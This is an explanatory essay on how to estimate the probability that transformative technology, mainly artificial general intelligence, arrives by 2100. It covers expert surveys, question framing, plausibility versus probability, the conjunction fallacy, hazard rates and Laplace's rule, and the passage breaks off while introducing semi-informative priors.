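# Estimating the probability of transformative technology this century

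## What is being forecast, and what the probability means

Transformative technology is technology that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The agricultural revolution moved most of humanity from foraging to farming over several thousand years, and the industrial revolution replaced muscle with machines and fossil fuel within a few generations. Governments, research funders and scientists would like to know whether anything comparable will happen before 2100, and a modest literature tries to estimate the probability. Most of it now concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, though definitions vary. Older candidates include fusion power and molecular manufacturing, which would build goods with machines that position individual molecules. Researchers can also test their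 methods on nuclear fission, whose outcome is known, since it went from discovery in 1938 to a weapon in 1945.

Insurers can price fire cover using records of many thousands of fires. Industrial revolutions are too rare for that, so any probability of transformative technology this century rests heavily on judgement. If the event isn't clearly defined, that judgement can go wrong before anyone weighs the evidence, because two people who both answer "40 percent" may be forecasting different events.

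### An event that someone could check

"As large as the industrial revolution" describes the size of an effect, which has no clear start date. Historians still argue about when the industrial revolution began, two centuries later. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the comparison in the AI literature to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Forecasters who use his definition often replace it with something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. These measures are not equivalent, because machines could take over much office work while the economy kept growing at 5 percent a year.

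A usable forecasting question names an event, a deadline and a rule that an outsider could use to decide afterwards whether the event happened. Disagreement among AI researchers about AGI shows why the rule matters. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that, of 103 AI researchers Cybernews surveyed in October 2026, 22.3 percent said AGI already exists and 3.9 percent said nobody can ever build it. The sample is small, but all 103 were given the same definition of AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. If specialists looking at the same systems cannot agree whether AGI already exists, a probability that it will exist by 2050 has no clear meaning.

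Forecasting websites have to write criteria precise enough for a moderator to apply. Sarma and colleagues point out that such criteria narrow the target, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier because the narrower target is somewhat easier to reach.

### What AI researchers answered, and to which question

The best evidence on how much the wording matters comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, of whom 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answers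 concerned "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three pairs and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50 percent in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. Writers often call these the median dates. Half of the averaged probability lies before each date, but neither is the median respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that both the fitting and the averaging require judgements from the analyst, so the headline years depend partly on the method as well as on the researchers' answers.

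The gap of 69 years between the answers about tasks (24 years) and occupations (93 years) is very hard to defend. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every occupation at about the same time. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the difference. They note that respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science only in the question about tasks. They also note that the question about occupations came after others on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps picturing a surgeon at work makes respondents more cautious. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered during their career. Projecting that pace forward gave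 a median of 19 years, close to the answer about tasks.

Researchers in the field give well over even odds that the event will happen by 2100 when asked about tasks, but less than even odds when asked about occupations.

AI Impacts collected answers for a newer round of the survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last row of the table comes from Portfolio and the others from Grace and colleagues.

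| Survey round | 50% for every task | 50% for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates in both columns have moved earlier since 2022, and the date for occupations now falls just within this century. The rounds asked nearly the same questions, so differences in wording cannot easily explain the change, and its direction deserves more trust than any single year in the table. The sample calls for some caution. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10 percent; after removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to build its list.

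The forecast date also depends on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023 half of the participants received fixed probabilities and supplied the years ("in how many years will the chance be 50 percent?"), while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For every task, even odds were 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, although the event was the same. A forecaster can check for this effect in her own thinking by answering both ways and comparing the answers.

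### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages in the arrival of a technology, because years may pass between one stage and the next. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Next, it is deployed in widely used products and workflows. The third stage, social transformation, begins when productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states measurably shift. On their account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

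People disagree about how long the later stages take. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Few forecasters estimate separately when a capability will exist and how long its deployment will then take, but Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's list of his own odds, does. He gives a 50 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs exists by 2034, and a 50 percent chance that AI actually does half of such jobs less than ten years after that. Medians do not add exactly, but these two suggest deployment in the mid-2040s, about a decade after his headline date of 2034.

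Transformative technology is defined by the last stage, the transformation itself. Since the transformation cannot come before the capability that causes it, the probability of transformation by 2100 cannot be higher than the probability of capability by 2100. To estimate the probability of transformation, the forecaster has to multiply the probability of capability by the chance that the remaining stages follow by 2100.

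The AI Impacts surveys measure only the capability stage, because respondents were told to ignore adoption. In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues wrongly write that the estimate for full automation requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". A reader who trusted that sentence would conclude, without support from the survey, that AI researchers expect about seventy years to pass between the invention and its use. The report also attaches the 2047 date to machines that do most human professions as well as a typical human, which is an older and much easier target from a survey by Müller and Bostrom. It puts the effect of framing within one definition at 10 to 15 years, but the AI Impacts survey found 17. Its headline dates for 2022 and 2023 are correct. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting, that the drafts sometimes "conflated distinct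 concepts", and that human reviewers checked them. Whether or not this process caused the errors, it is safer to take the definitions from the surveys.

### The vocabulary of the probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Suppose a bet pays a dollar if a train arrives on time and otherwise nothing. Someone who would pay at most 70 cents for that bet has a credence of 70 percent that the train will arrive on time.

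A percentage in a forecasting report can be a prediction of what experts will say rather than the probability of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, at first presented 23 percent as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. A comment under the forum post *Introducing LEAP* corrected this, explaining that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say later that this scenario fitted best. An expert could be quite sure of that forecast and still think that the panelists who chose the scenario would be wrong.

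Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days to which she gave a 30 percent chance of rain. A single day provides almost no evidence of her calibration. The arrival of a transformative technology is also a single event, so evidence of calibration has to come from a forecaster's or method's record on other questions.

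A prior is the probability someone holds before considering a given piece of evidence. For example, if you think there is a 25 percent chance (odds of 1 to 3) that your neighbour is at home this evening, and then you notice that her lights are on, your prior is 25 percent.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If her lights are on 90 percent of the evenings she is in and 30 percent of the evenings she is out, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 3 by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 3, so your credence should rise to 50 percent. Evidence that is about as likely either way has a ratio near 1 and should barely change your credence, however vivid it is.

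A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question and uses to calculate a base rate. To forecast whether your new kitchen will run over schedule, you might use the last twenty kitchens the same builder fitted. If fifteen of those ran over, the base rate is 75 percent.

Forecasting from a class of similar past cases is called the outside view. The inside view uses the details of the case itself. For example, a planner might reason that a building job should take three weeks because the plumber comes on Monday and the tiles on Thursday. People who plan this way tend to leave out delays they cannot name in advance, but people who rely on the outside view can miss a real difference, such as a builder who has just doubled his staff.

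The inside view of transformative technology usually draws on technical trajectories and developmental paths. A technical trajectory is a series of measurements of performance, cost or scale that shows a technology improving over time. A developmental path is a sequence of steps that would lead from present technology to the target. Its completion probability is the probability that every step is finished by a stated date. Saying that every step will be finished by then is a much stronger claim than calling the target feasible or plausible.

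### From a yearly rate to the century

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. To turn it into a probability for a longer period, work out the chance that the event fails to happen in every single year and subtract that from one. With a constant hazard rate *h* over *N* years:

P = 1 − (1 − h)^N

There are 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100. If the annual probability is 1 percent, the chance that the technology doesn't arrive in any of those years is 0.99 to the power of 74, or about 0.48, so the probability that it arrives by the end of the century is about 52 percent. Adding the annual probabilities would give 74 percent, which is too high because it counts arrivals in years when the technology would already exist. By the same formula, a 20 percent probability by 2100 implies a constant annual probability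 of about 0.3 percent.

| Constant rate per year | Probability by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.3% | 20% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 3% | 90% |

Converting an annual probability into one for the rest of the century is a good check on intuition, since many people who would call 1 percent a year negligible would hesitate to accept "more likely than not this century".

A constant rate is rarely right, though. A technology that needs a plant with a ten-year construction time has a hazard rate of almost zero until somebody starts building. Rates rise when funding and the number of researchers grow or when an obstacle is removed, and they drop when funding is cut. The forecaster can account for these changes by giving each year its own rate and multiplying the yearly chances of non-arrival. If the rate is 3 percent a year for the fifteen years of an investment boom and 0.3 percent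 a year for the 59 years after it, the total probability by 2100 is 47 percent, and 37 of those percentage points fall before 2042. A constant rate of 0.85 percent a year reaches the same total but puts only 12 points in the first fifteen years, which would be a serious error for anyone deciding what to prepare for now.

Uncertainty about the rate also affects the forecast, even if the true rate never changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual rate is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.1 percent. Her probability for the century should be the average of the probabilities those rates imply, 78 percent and 7 percent, which is about 42 percent. Averaging the rates first would give 1.05 percent a year and 54 percent for the century, which is too high. If the technology has still not arrived by the end of 2059, the 33 years without it favour the low rate by a likelihood ratio of nearly 2.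 Her credence in the low rate should by then have risen from 50 to about 65 percent, and her estimate for the following year should have fallen from 1.05 percent to about 0.76 percent.

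## Possible, feasible, plausible and probable

People who argue for a transformative technology usually say that it is possible (it breaks no law of physics), feasible (engineers could build it) or plausible (a sensible person can picture the steps). Hardly any of them propose an annual rate of arrival. All three claims can be true while the probability of arrival by 2100 is anywhere between almost 0 and almost 1. A forecaster has to work out which claim each argument supports.

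### A scale of claims

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann sorts claims about technology into increasingly strict grades. In the table below, every example except the last passes the test in its own row but not the test in the next.

| Grade | Test added at this grade | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | It involves no contradiction | A perpetual motion machine |
| Physically possible | It breaks no law of nature | Time travel |
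| Technically possible | It is within human capability and the conditions on Earth | A tunnel under the Atlantic |
| Feasible | It serves its purpose and fits the existing limits of money, time, law, infrastructure and public acceptance | City transport by horse-drawn bus |
| Plausible | People can imagine it fairly easily and would not be very surprised by it | Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to slow global warming |
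| Probable | Its probability is high enough to call it likely | A larger share of electric cars on the road in 2030 than today |

All the examples except electric cars are Nordmann's. Physicists might disagree with him about time travel. His only claim about reflecting sunlight is that experts who assess the idea must find it plausible, since they would otherwise have no reason to assess it.

The rows of the table call for different kinds of evidence. To challenge a claim in the first four rows, a critic looks for a conflict with logic, a law of nature, human skill or a budget. Plausibility depends on whether people can give an intelligible account of how the technology would come about. Probability depends on experience, such as how often comparable projects have succeeded, which a more vivid account doesn't provide.

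Feasibility is the most awkward grade to apply to a forecast that runs to 2100. Nordmann judges it against a given world, with that world's laws, prices and infrastructure, and today's will not last another 74 years. He expects some people to object that a technology can be feasible even if engineers still have to fix faults and parliaments still have to change laws, and he leaves open how far the word can be stretched. Feasibility can also depend on what the technology is for. Nordmann calls a hydrogen economy infeasible for as long as providing the fuel takes more energy than it yields. Making hydrogen from water always takes more energy than burning it returns. But charging a battery also takes more energy than the battery gives back, and people still buy batteries because they want to store energy.

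AI Impacts used the word "feasibility" more loosely than Nordmann does when it asked researchers to think about it. Respondents had to consider cost, because the machines had to work more cheaply than people, but they didn't have to consider law or public acceptance, which Nordmann includes.

"Plausible" is looser still. Nordmann points out that putting "plausible" first nearly erases the large difference, in ordinary speech, between saying that something can happen and saying that it will. If one expert finds it plausible that machines can do a surgeon's work and another finds it plausible that they will, it is hard to say what the second has added. He also defines the plausible as the "seriously possible", and "serious" mixes likelihood with importance and how much people worry. A government might commission a study of a technology mainly because the consequences would be enormous. Readers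 would misunderstand the study's purpose if they took it as a sign that the technology is likely.

Nordmann's scale gives probabilities only to plausible things, but forecasters should give them to implausible things too. Nordmann himself says that the real world contains much that once appeared improbable or even implausible, and if such things happen, they deserve some credence beforehand. Each may deserve very little, but there are so many that together they could add several percentage points to a forecast. Plausible things can also be very improbable, such as the house next door burning down this year.

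### Everything possible, given enough time

People often use the slogan "What can be done, will be done" to jump from the second or third row of the table to the last. Nordmann objects that people who reason this way treat whatever is physically or technically possible as very likely to become real, and he asks whether they give politics any role in what happens. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) defends a more careful version, which he calls the technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

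Bostrom argues that decisions about research funding change the order and timing of inventions but not which capabilities people eventually obtain. If nobody works on a capability directly, someone may reach it by an indirect route, or instruments and general understanding may improve so much that it takes very little effort. He accepts that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. People might also never develop a technology that they could, even if research in general continued. Finally, the proviso would fail if research stopped for good before the work was complete.

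Even if the conjecture is true and the proviso holds, a forecaster cannot infer from it when a technology will arrive. A technology with a constant hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year is practically certain to arrive if research continues for long enough, but its probability of arriving by the end of 2100 is about 0.7 percent, and it would take almost 7,000 years to reach even odds. A worldwide ban that held for a century and then lapsed would be consistent with the conjecture, but it would rule out arrival by 2100. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, so the conjecture also does not cover deployment, which transformation depends on.

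Evidence that a technology is physically possible deserves some weight. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a machine is physically possible, and a 20 percent chance that it arrives by 2100 if it is. Her overall probability that it arrives by 2100 is 10 percent. If someone then proves that the machine breaks no physical law, that probability should rise to 20 percent. It should rise further only if she also learns something about how to build the machine.

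Bostrom thinks researchers can sometimes produce such evidence long before anyone can build the technology. He recommends what Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular manufacturing, calls theoretical applied science. Its practitioners derive a design's properties from established physics or simulate the design on a computer. If they do this well, they may establish that the design belongs in the second row of Nordmann's table, but they have not yet considered whether anyone will pay to build it.

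### Plausibility squared

Many claims about technology describe what would follow from an invention that does not exist yet. One of Nordmann's examples is the claim that doctors will plausibly be able to cure many genetic diseases once scientists can control RNA expression (roughly, how cells read out their genes) down to the single atom. The part about cures sounds reasonable, and the word "once" can lead readers to accept the part about RNA without examining it. Claims about AGI's economic effects often have the same form.

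Nordmann calls it plausibility squared when a speaker judges both what is plausible in a certain future world and how plausible it is that this world will succeed the present one. The two judgements can differ widely. In a world where the police could read minds, it would be quite plausible for them to arrest people before a crime, but Nordmann considers that world totally implausible. Conversely, he finds a climate catastrophe quite plausible, but thinks it extremely implausible that people living through one would hang huge mirrors between the Earth and the sun.

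Nordmann advises rewriting such claims before arguing about them. One way is to drop the prediction, treat the mind-reading world as imaginary, and ask only whether anyone would want to live there and whether research should aim for it. The other is to treat mind reading as an immediate extension of current research, so that the argument concerns present trends. He expects many claims to fail this second treatment and suspects that perhaps all of them should. He doubts that expert panels or any other method of foresight can settle the claims as they stand, and would rather government advisers avoided them altogether.

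A forecaster who has to answer a question about 2100 can't avoid them, but she can combine the two judgements using conditional probability. Nordmann leaves this tool aside, though he mentions that someone might devise an index for the purpose. Suppose she gives a 10 percent probability to precise control of RNA by 2100, and in that case an 80 percent probability to cures for many genetic diseases by the same date. The whole scenario then has a probability of 8 percent. Suppose she also thinks that, without such control, researchers would have a 30 percent chance of finding the cures another way. That adds 27 points, so the probability of the cures is 35 percent, and the original scenario accounts for less than a quarter of it.

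Nordmann's deeper objection is that people in the future will have different expectations and values, and nobody today can judge from their point of view. The arithmetic doesn't answer this. The objection has little force against a forecast that a machine will work, but much more against a forecast that people will accept it. Acceptance matters here because a technology can't be transformative if people refuse to use it.

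### Scenarios with and without probabilities

Governments and companies often study the future through scenarios, short accounts of how events might unfold. Scenario writers have disagreed for decades about whether to assign probabilities to them. The futurist Ruud van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that his colleagues used the three words interchangeably, and argued that distinguishing them would clarify what a study of the future is meant to achieve.

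Many scenario planners go further and deliberately leave probability out. In the most common method, Intuitive Logics, a group draws a diagram of what causes certain outcomes, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic. For each outcome, the group chooses the highest and lowest values its members consider plausible. It then takes the two outcomes that are most uncertain and would matter most, combines their high and low values in all four possible ways, and writes a story for each combination.

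Planners who work this way say that a probability rests on past events and present knowledge, both of which may badly understate how strange the future could be. An analyst who knows little about a danger may give it a low number, and the client may stop thinking about it. Their critics reply that a judgement of plausibility rests on past events and present knowledge too. Some people in the field reject the choice between the two camps and look for ways of combining them, and that is probably the most useful position for a forecaster. She can write scenarios first, to find possibilities she would otherwise have missed, and estimate probabilities afterwards. (Some people object to putting numbers on such events at all, which is a separate argument.)

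The case for "plausible" assumes that the word gets people to consider a wider range of outcomes than "probable" does. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. They recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant studied diagrams of the causes behind two quantities, monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median house price in the United Kingdom, along with the figures for August 2021. Participants then gave high and low values for a date six to twelve months later. The researchers asked one group for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" ones and the third for "probable" ones. Whether a diagram was simple or complex made no significant difference.

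The table gives the average distance between the high and the low value, as a simple average over the two kinds of diagram.

| Word in the instruction | House price | Monthly COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |

The word "surprising" roughly doubled the range for house prices, while "plausible" widened it much less. In their abstract, Derbyshire and colleagues write that the "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, but their detailed results are more mixed. The range for house prices was significantly wider under "plausible" than under "probable" (p = 0.039), but only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. They found no significant difference for COVID-19 deaths. A study of this size could easily miss a modest effect, so the safest reading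 is that "plausible" broadens people's thinking a little, but much less than scenario planners have hoped.

The COVID-19 result for "surprising" is weaker evidence than it looks. Among people who saw the simple diagram, the average range was about 40,000 deaths with a standard deviation of about 124,000, so a few enormous answers must have pulled the average up. Among those who saw the complex diagram, "surprising" and "plausible" gave almost the same range, 10,100 and 10,700. The house price results are better evidence. Participants also worked alone online for about twenty minutes, whereas real scenario planners are usually specialists who meet as a group, sometimes for several days.

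At the end, Derbyshire and colleagues asked the participants what their word meant to them. People in the "plausible" group distinguished two ideas. They grouped together statements about evidence and frequency, such as "has happened many times before", and separately grouped statements about having a coherent cause, a compelling story and nothing to block the outcome. People in the "surprising" group merged the two sets into a single idea of what is unsurprising. People seem to be able to tell a good story from a likely event when asked directly, but the distinction seems to have only a modest effect on the numbers they write down.

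Before settling on a range of dates for a technology, a forecaster can apply the only instruction that clearly worked by writing down one arrival date she would find surprisingly early and another she would find surprisingly late.

### How added detail raises a judged probability

A compelling story can also push people into an error of logic. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 participants at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

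An invasion and a break in relations together cannot be more probable than the break alone, because every future that contains both also contains the break. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for both, more than three times as high. (The averages are geometric means, which suit answers that differ by factors of ten.) Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy. They found smaller effects of the same kind with other questions, including one they asked students in Canada.

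| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break in relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Congress participants | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30 percent | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Congress participants | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America (California in the second version) drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

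Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect through the link between cause and outcome. It is easier to ask how likely a break would be if Russia invaded Poland than to ask how likely it is that both will happen. The answer to the first question is much higher, and it raises the estimate for the second. To test whether the causal link mattered, they asked students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, and so could not help explain the heart attack, only 29 percent made the mistake.

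In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies the result to writing about future technology. He imagines a forecast in which China refuses to abide by an agreement on nanotechnology, and an arms race follows that ends in nanotechnological war. The listener should ask how anyone knows that the country will be China. Each detail needs its own evidence, because evidence for one part of the story does not support the rest. Yudkowsky suggests that the analysts in Istanbul might have done better if they had considered a break in relations "for any reason" and looked for other reasons before answering.

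A reader's comment under *Burdensome Details* defends the analysts. If an invasion of Poland was the only likely cause of a break and nobody in the first group thought of it, the second group had useful information that the first lacked and could reasonably give a higher number. On this account, the first group's mistake was failing to think of the invasion. Tversky and Kahneman's research gives this some support. They report that suggesting a motive raises the judged probability of an action most when people would not have thought of the motive themselves. They suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption will already think of high prices.

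The defence may explain part of the result in Istanbul, but it is hard to say how much. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so professional forecasters had presumably heard of the danger, but they may not have thought of it when a question mentioned only the United States and the Soviet Union. Even so, according to another comment, either the first group's estimate was too low, the second group's was too high, or both.

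An overlooked cause cannot explain the heart attack result, because every student in that study saw both statements side by side. Nor is the error only a matter of people reading "had a heart attack" as "had a heart attack and was young", because it also appeared in a bet that didn't use the words "and" or "probability". Tversky and Kahneman offered 260 students a bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students could back the sequence red-green-red-red-red, or the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does too, so it is always the worse bet. But its share of green is closer to the die's, and 65% of the students who played for real money chose it.

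Even so, simple changes to the question can make the error less common. In another version of the heart attack question, students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave the second group a higher figure than the first. When students also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, 31 percent made the error. When they estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group instead of giving percentages, 25 percent made it, and with both changes, 11 percent did.

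A forecaster can learn from a detailed scenario for a new technology without committing the conjunction fallacy. If the scenario includes a cause she had overlooked, she should first raise her probability that the technology arrives by any route. She should then estimate the probability of that particular scenario, which must be lower than the total unless no other route exists.

### Splitting a forecast into cases

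Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability one scenario at a time also tends to make people overestimate a plan's chance of success, because success follows a single series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many unlikely ways. One remedy is to list the ways the plan could fail and give each a probability, but people who do this often assign too much probability in total.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics about alternative versions of history. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory tended to reject the idea that an event they could already explain had nearly turned out differently. Detailed scenarios could make experts less certain, but when they broke the alternatives into more specific cases, the probabilities they gave added up to more than 1, which is impossible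 for mutually exclusive outcomes. Each case seemed more likely once they had pictured it, and they did not lower the probabilities of the others enough.

The same thing can happen with a technology. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40 percent probability that it arrives by 2100 and a 60 percent probability that it does not. She then divides non-arrival by its main cause and gives 30 percent to a technical obstacle, 20 percent to a lack of money, 15 percent to a ban and 20 percent to a war or other disaster. These add up to 85 percent, which brings her total to 125 percent. If she scales everything down in proportion, arrival falls to 32 percent.

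Now suppose she had instead divided arrival into three technical routes, given them 25, 20 and 15 percent, and left non-arrival whole at 60 percent. Her total would be 120 percent, and scaling it to 100 would put arrival at 50 percent. She has learned nothing about the technology in either case, yet her forecasts differ by 18 points depending on which side she described in more detail. She can reduce the distortion by dividing both sides about equally finely and comparing the result with her original figure. If the two differ, she should be able to name something she learned along the way that explains the change.

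## Starting probabilities for a technology that has never existed

A forecaster needs a starting probability, but a technology that has never existed has no past record on which to base one. Many people would start very low, because a century that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did sounds too extraordinary to expect. They would want exceptionally good evidence before taking the idea seriously.

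### Whether a radical century is too extraordinary to expect

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggests that people who find a claim "too wild" usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder may argue well that her start-up will be the next Google, but almost all of the many founders who believed this about their own companies were wrong. She may still be right, but she needs to show how her company differs from theirs. The low starting probability determines how much evidence she needs, which Karnofsky calls the burden of proof.

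The simple way to set a prior that this century will be radical is to count centuries. The philosopher William MacAskill argues along these lines in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, and Karnofsky puts numbers on a similar argument. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total. Only one can be the most important, so the prior that it is this one lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

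Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random draw. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the very first humans, and an early century is a more plausible candidate for the decisive one than a late century. For most of the past there were also few people and hardly any cumulative technical progress, and civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. He thinks it reasonable to expect humanity to found a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give that a 10 percent chance within the next 100 centuries. Either way, any given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. His own estimate for this century is 15 to 30 percent, which he describes as about a hundred times higher, though his figures make it 150 to 300 times higher.

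A forecaster who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 to reach 15 percent, and one who starts at 1 in 100,000 needs a ratio of about 18,000. Everyday evidence can be that strong. If a newspaper reports that ticket 48,213 has won a lottery with 100,000 tickets, a reader who gave that ticket a 1 in 100,000 chance the day before should now be nearly certain that it won. The report is strong evidence because newspapers rarely print the wrong number, and an error would be unlikely to produce 48,213 in particular.

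Arguments about the future are much less reliable than lottery results. Karnofsky accepts that many people throughout history have claimed enormous stakes for their own cause, and that most must have been wrong. An argument that people could have made just as well in any century has a likelihood ratio near 1, so useful evidence has to be something that earlier centuries lacked. Karnofsky points out that software came to compete with people at recognising speech and images less than a hundred years after the first programmable general-purpose computer, and that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history.

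Counting centuries is also a much weaker argument against a transformative technology arriving this century than against this century being the most important, because only one century can be the most important but any number can produce a transformative technology. The definition refers to two revolutions, and two in the roughly 100 centuries since farming began is a rate of 2 percent a century, before allowing for the faster pace of research today.

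Karnofsky gives the two claims different probabilities. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three. If it arrives, he sees at least a 50 percent chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50 percent chance that whatever replaces them can create a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. Multiplying the three gives about one in six. A reader who finds the second and third estimates unbelievable can reject the combined figure and still accept the first estimate.

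### Laplace's rule of succession

A rate of 2 percent a century gives the same probability for the year 1026 as for the year 2026. A forecaster can be more specific by considering how long people have tried and failed to build the technology. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of problem.

Suppose that every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, but nobody knows what *p* is. Before the first trial, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all the possible values of *p* gives

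P(n failures in a row) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same integral, the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails when *n* have failed already, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

P(success next, after n failures) = 1/(n + 2)

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days should give a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it rises tomorrow. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then calculating the fraction of successes. Without the imaginary success, the estimated probability of a new technology would stay at zero until someone built it.

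AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year counts as a trial and nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026 (which some of the researchers Cybernews surveyed would dispute), there have been 70 failures. The rule gives 1/72, or 1.4 percent, for 2027. To find the chance of failure in all 74 years to the end of 2100, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

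71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145 = 71/145

Every number cancels except the first and the last. The probability that AGI arrives by 2100 is 1 − 71/145, or about 51 percent.

That would be a remarkably strong conclusion to draw from 70 years of failure, and it follows from an implausible starting assumption. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, points out that the same rule implies a 50 percent chance in 1956 of AGI within the first year of work and 91 percent within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the trial length the forecaster chooses, ranging from 83 percent for two-year trials to 99 percent for one-month trials.

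After 70 years, the length of each trial no longer matters, and monthly trials also give 51 percent for 2100. The initial optimism still matters, because Laplace's rule allows only one reason for doubt, the failures so far. Davidson gives the example of someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for about another month. Most buildings last much longer, and anyone who knows that should take it into account. He adds that the rule becomes roughly right for something that has gone on far longer than anyone expected, because by then its record outweighs whatever people believed at the start.

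### Semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster include some general knowledge about how hard such projects are. She chooses four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance she would have given to success on the very first trial.
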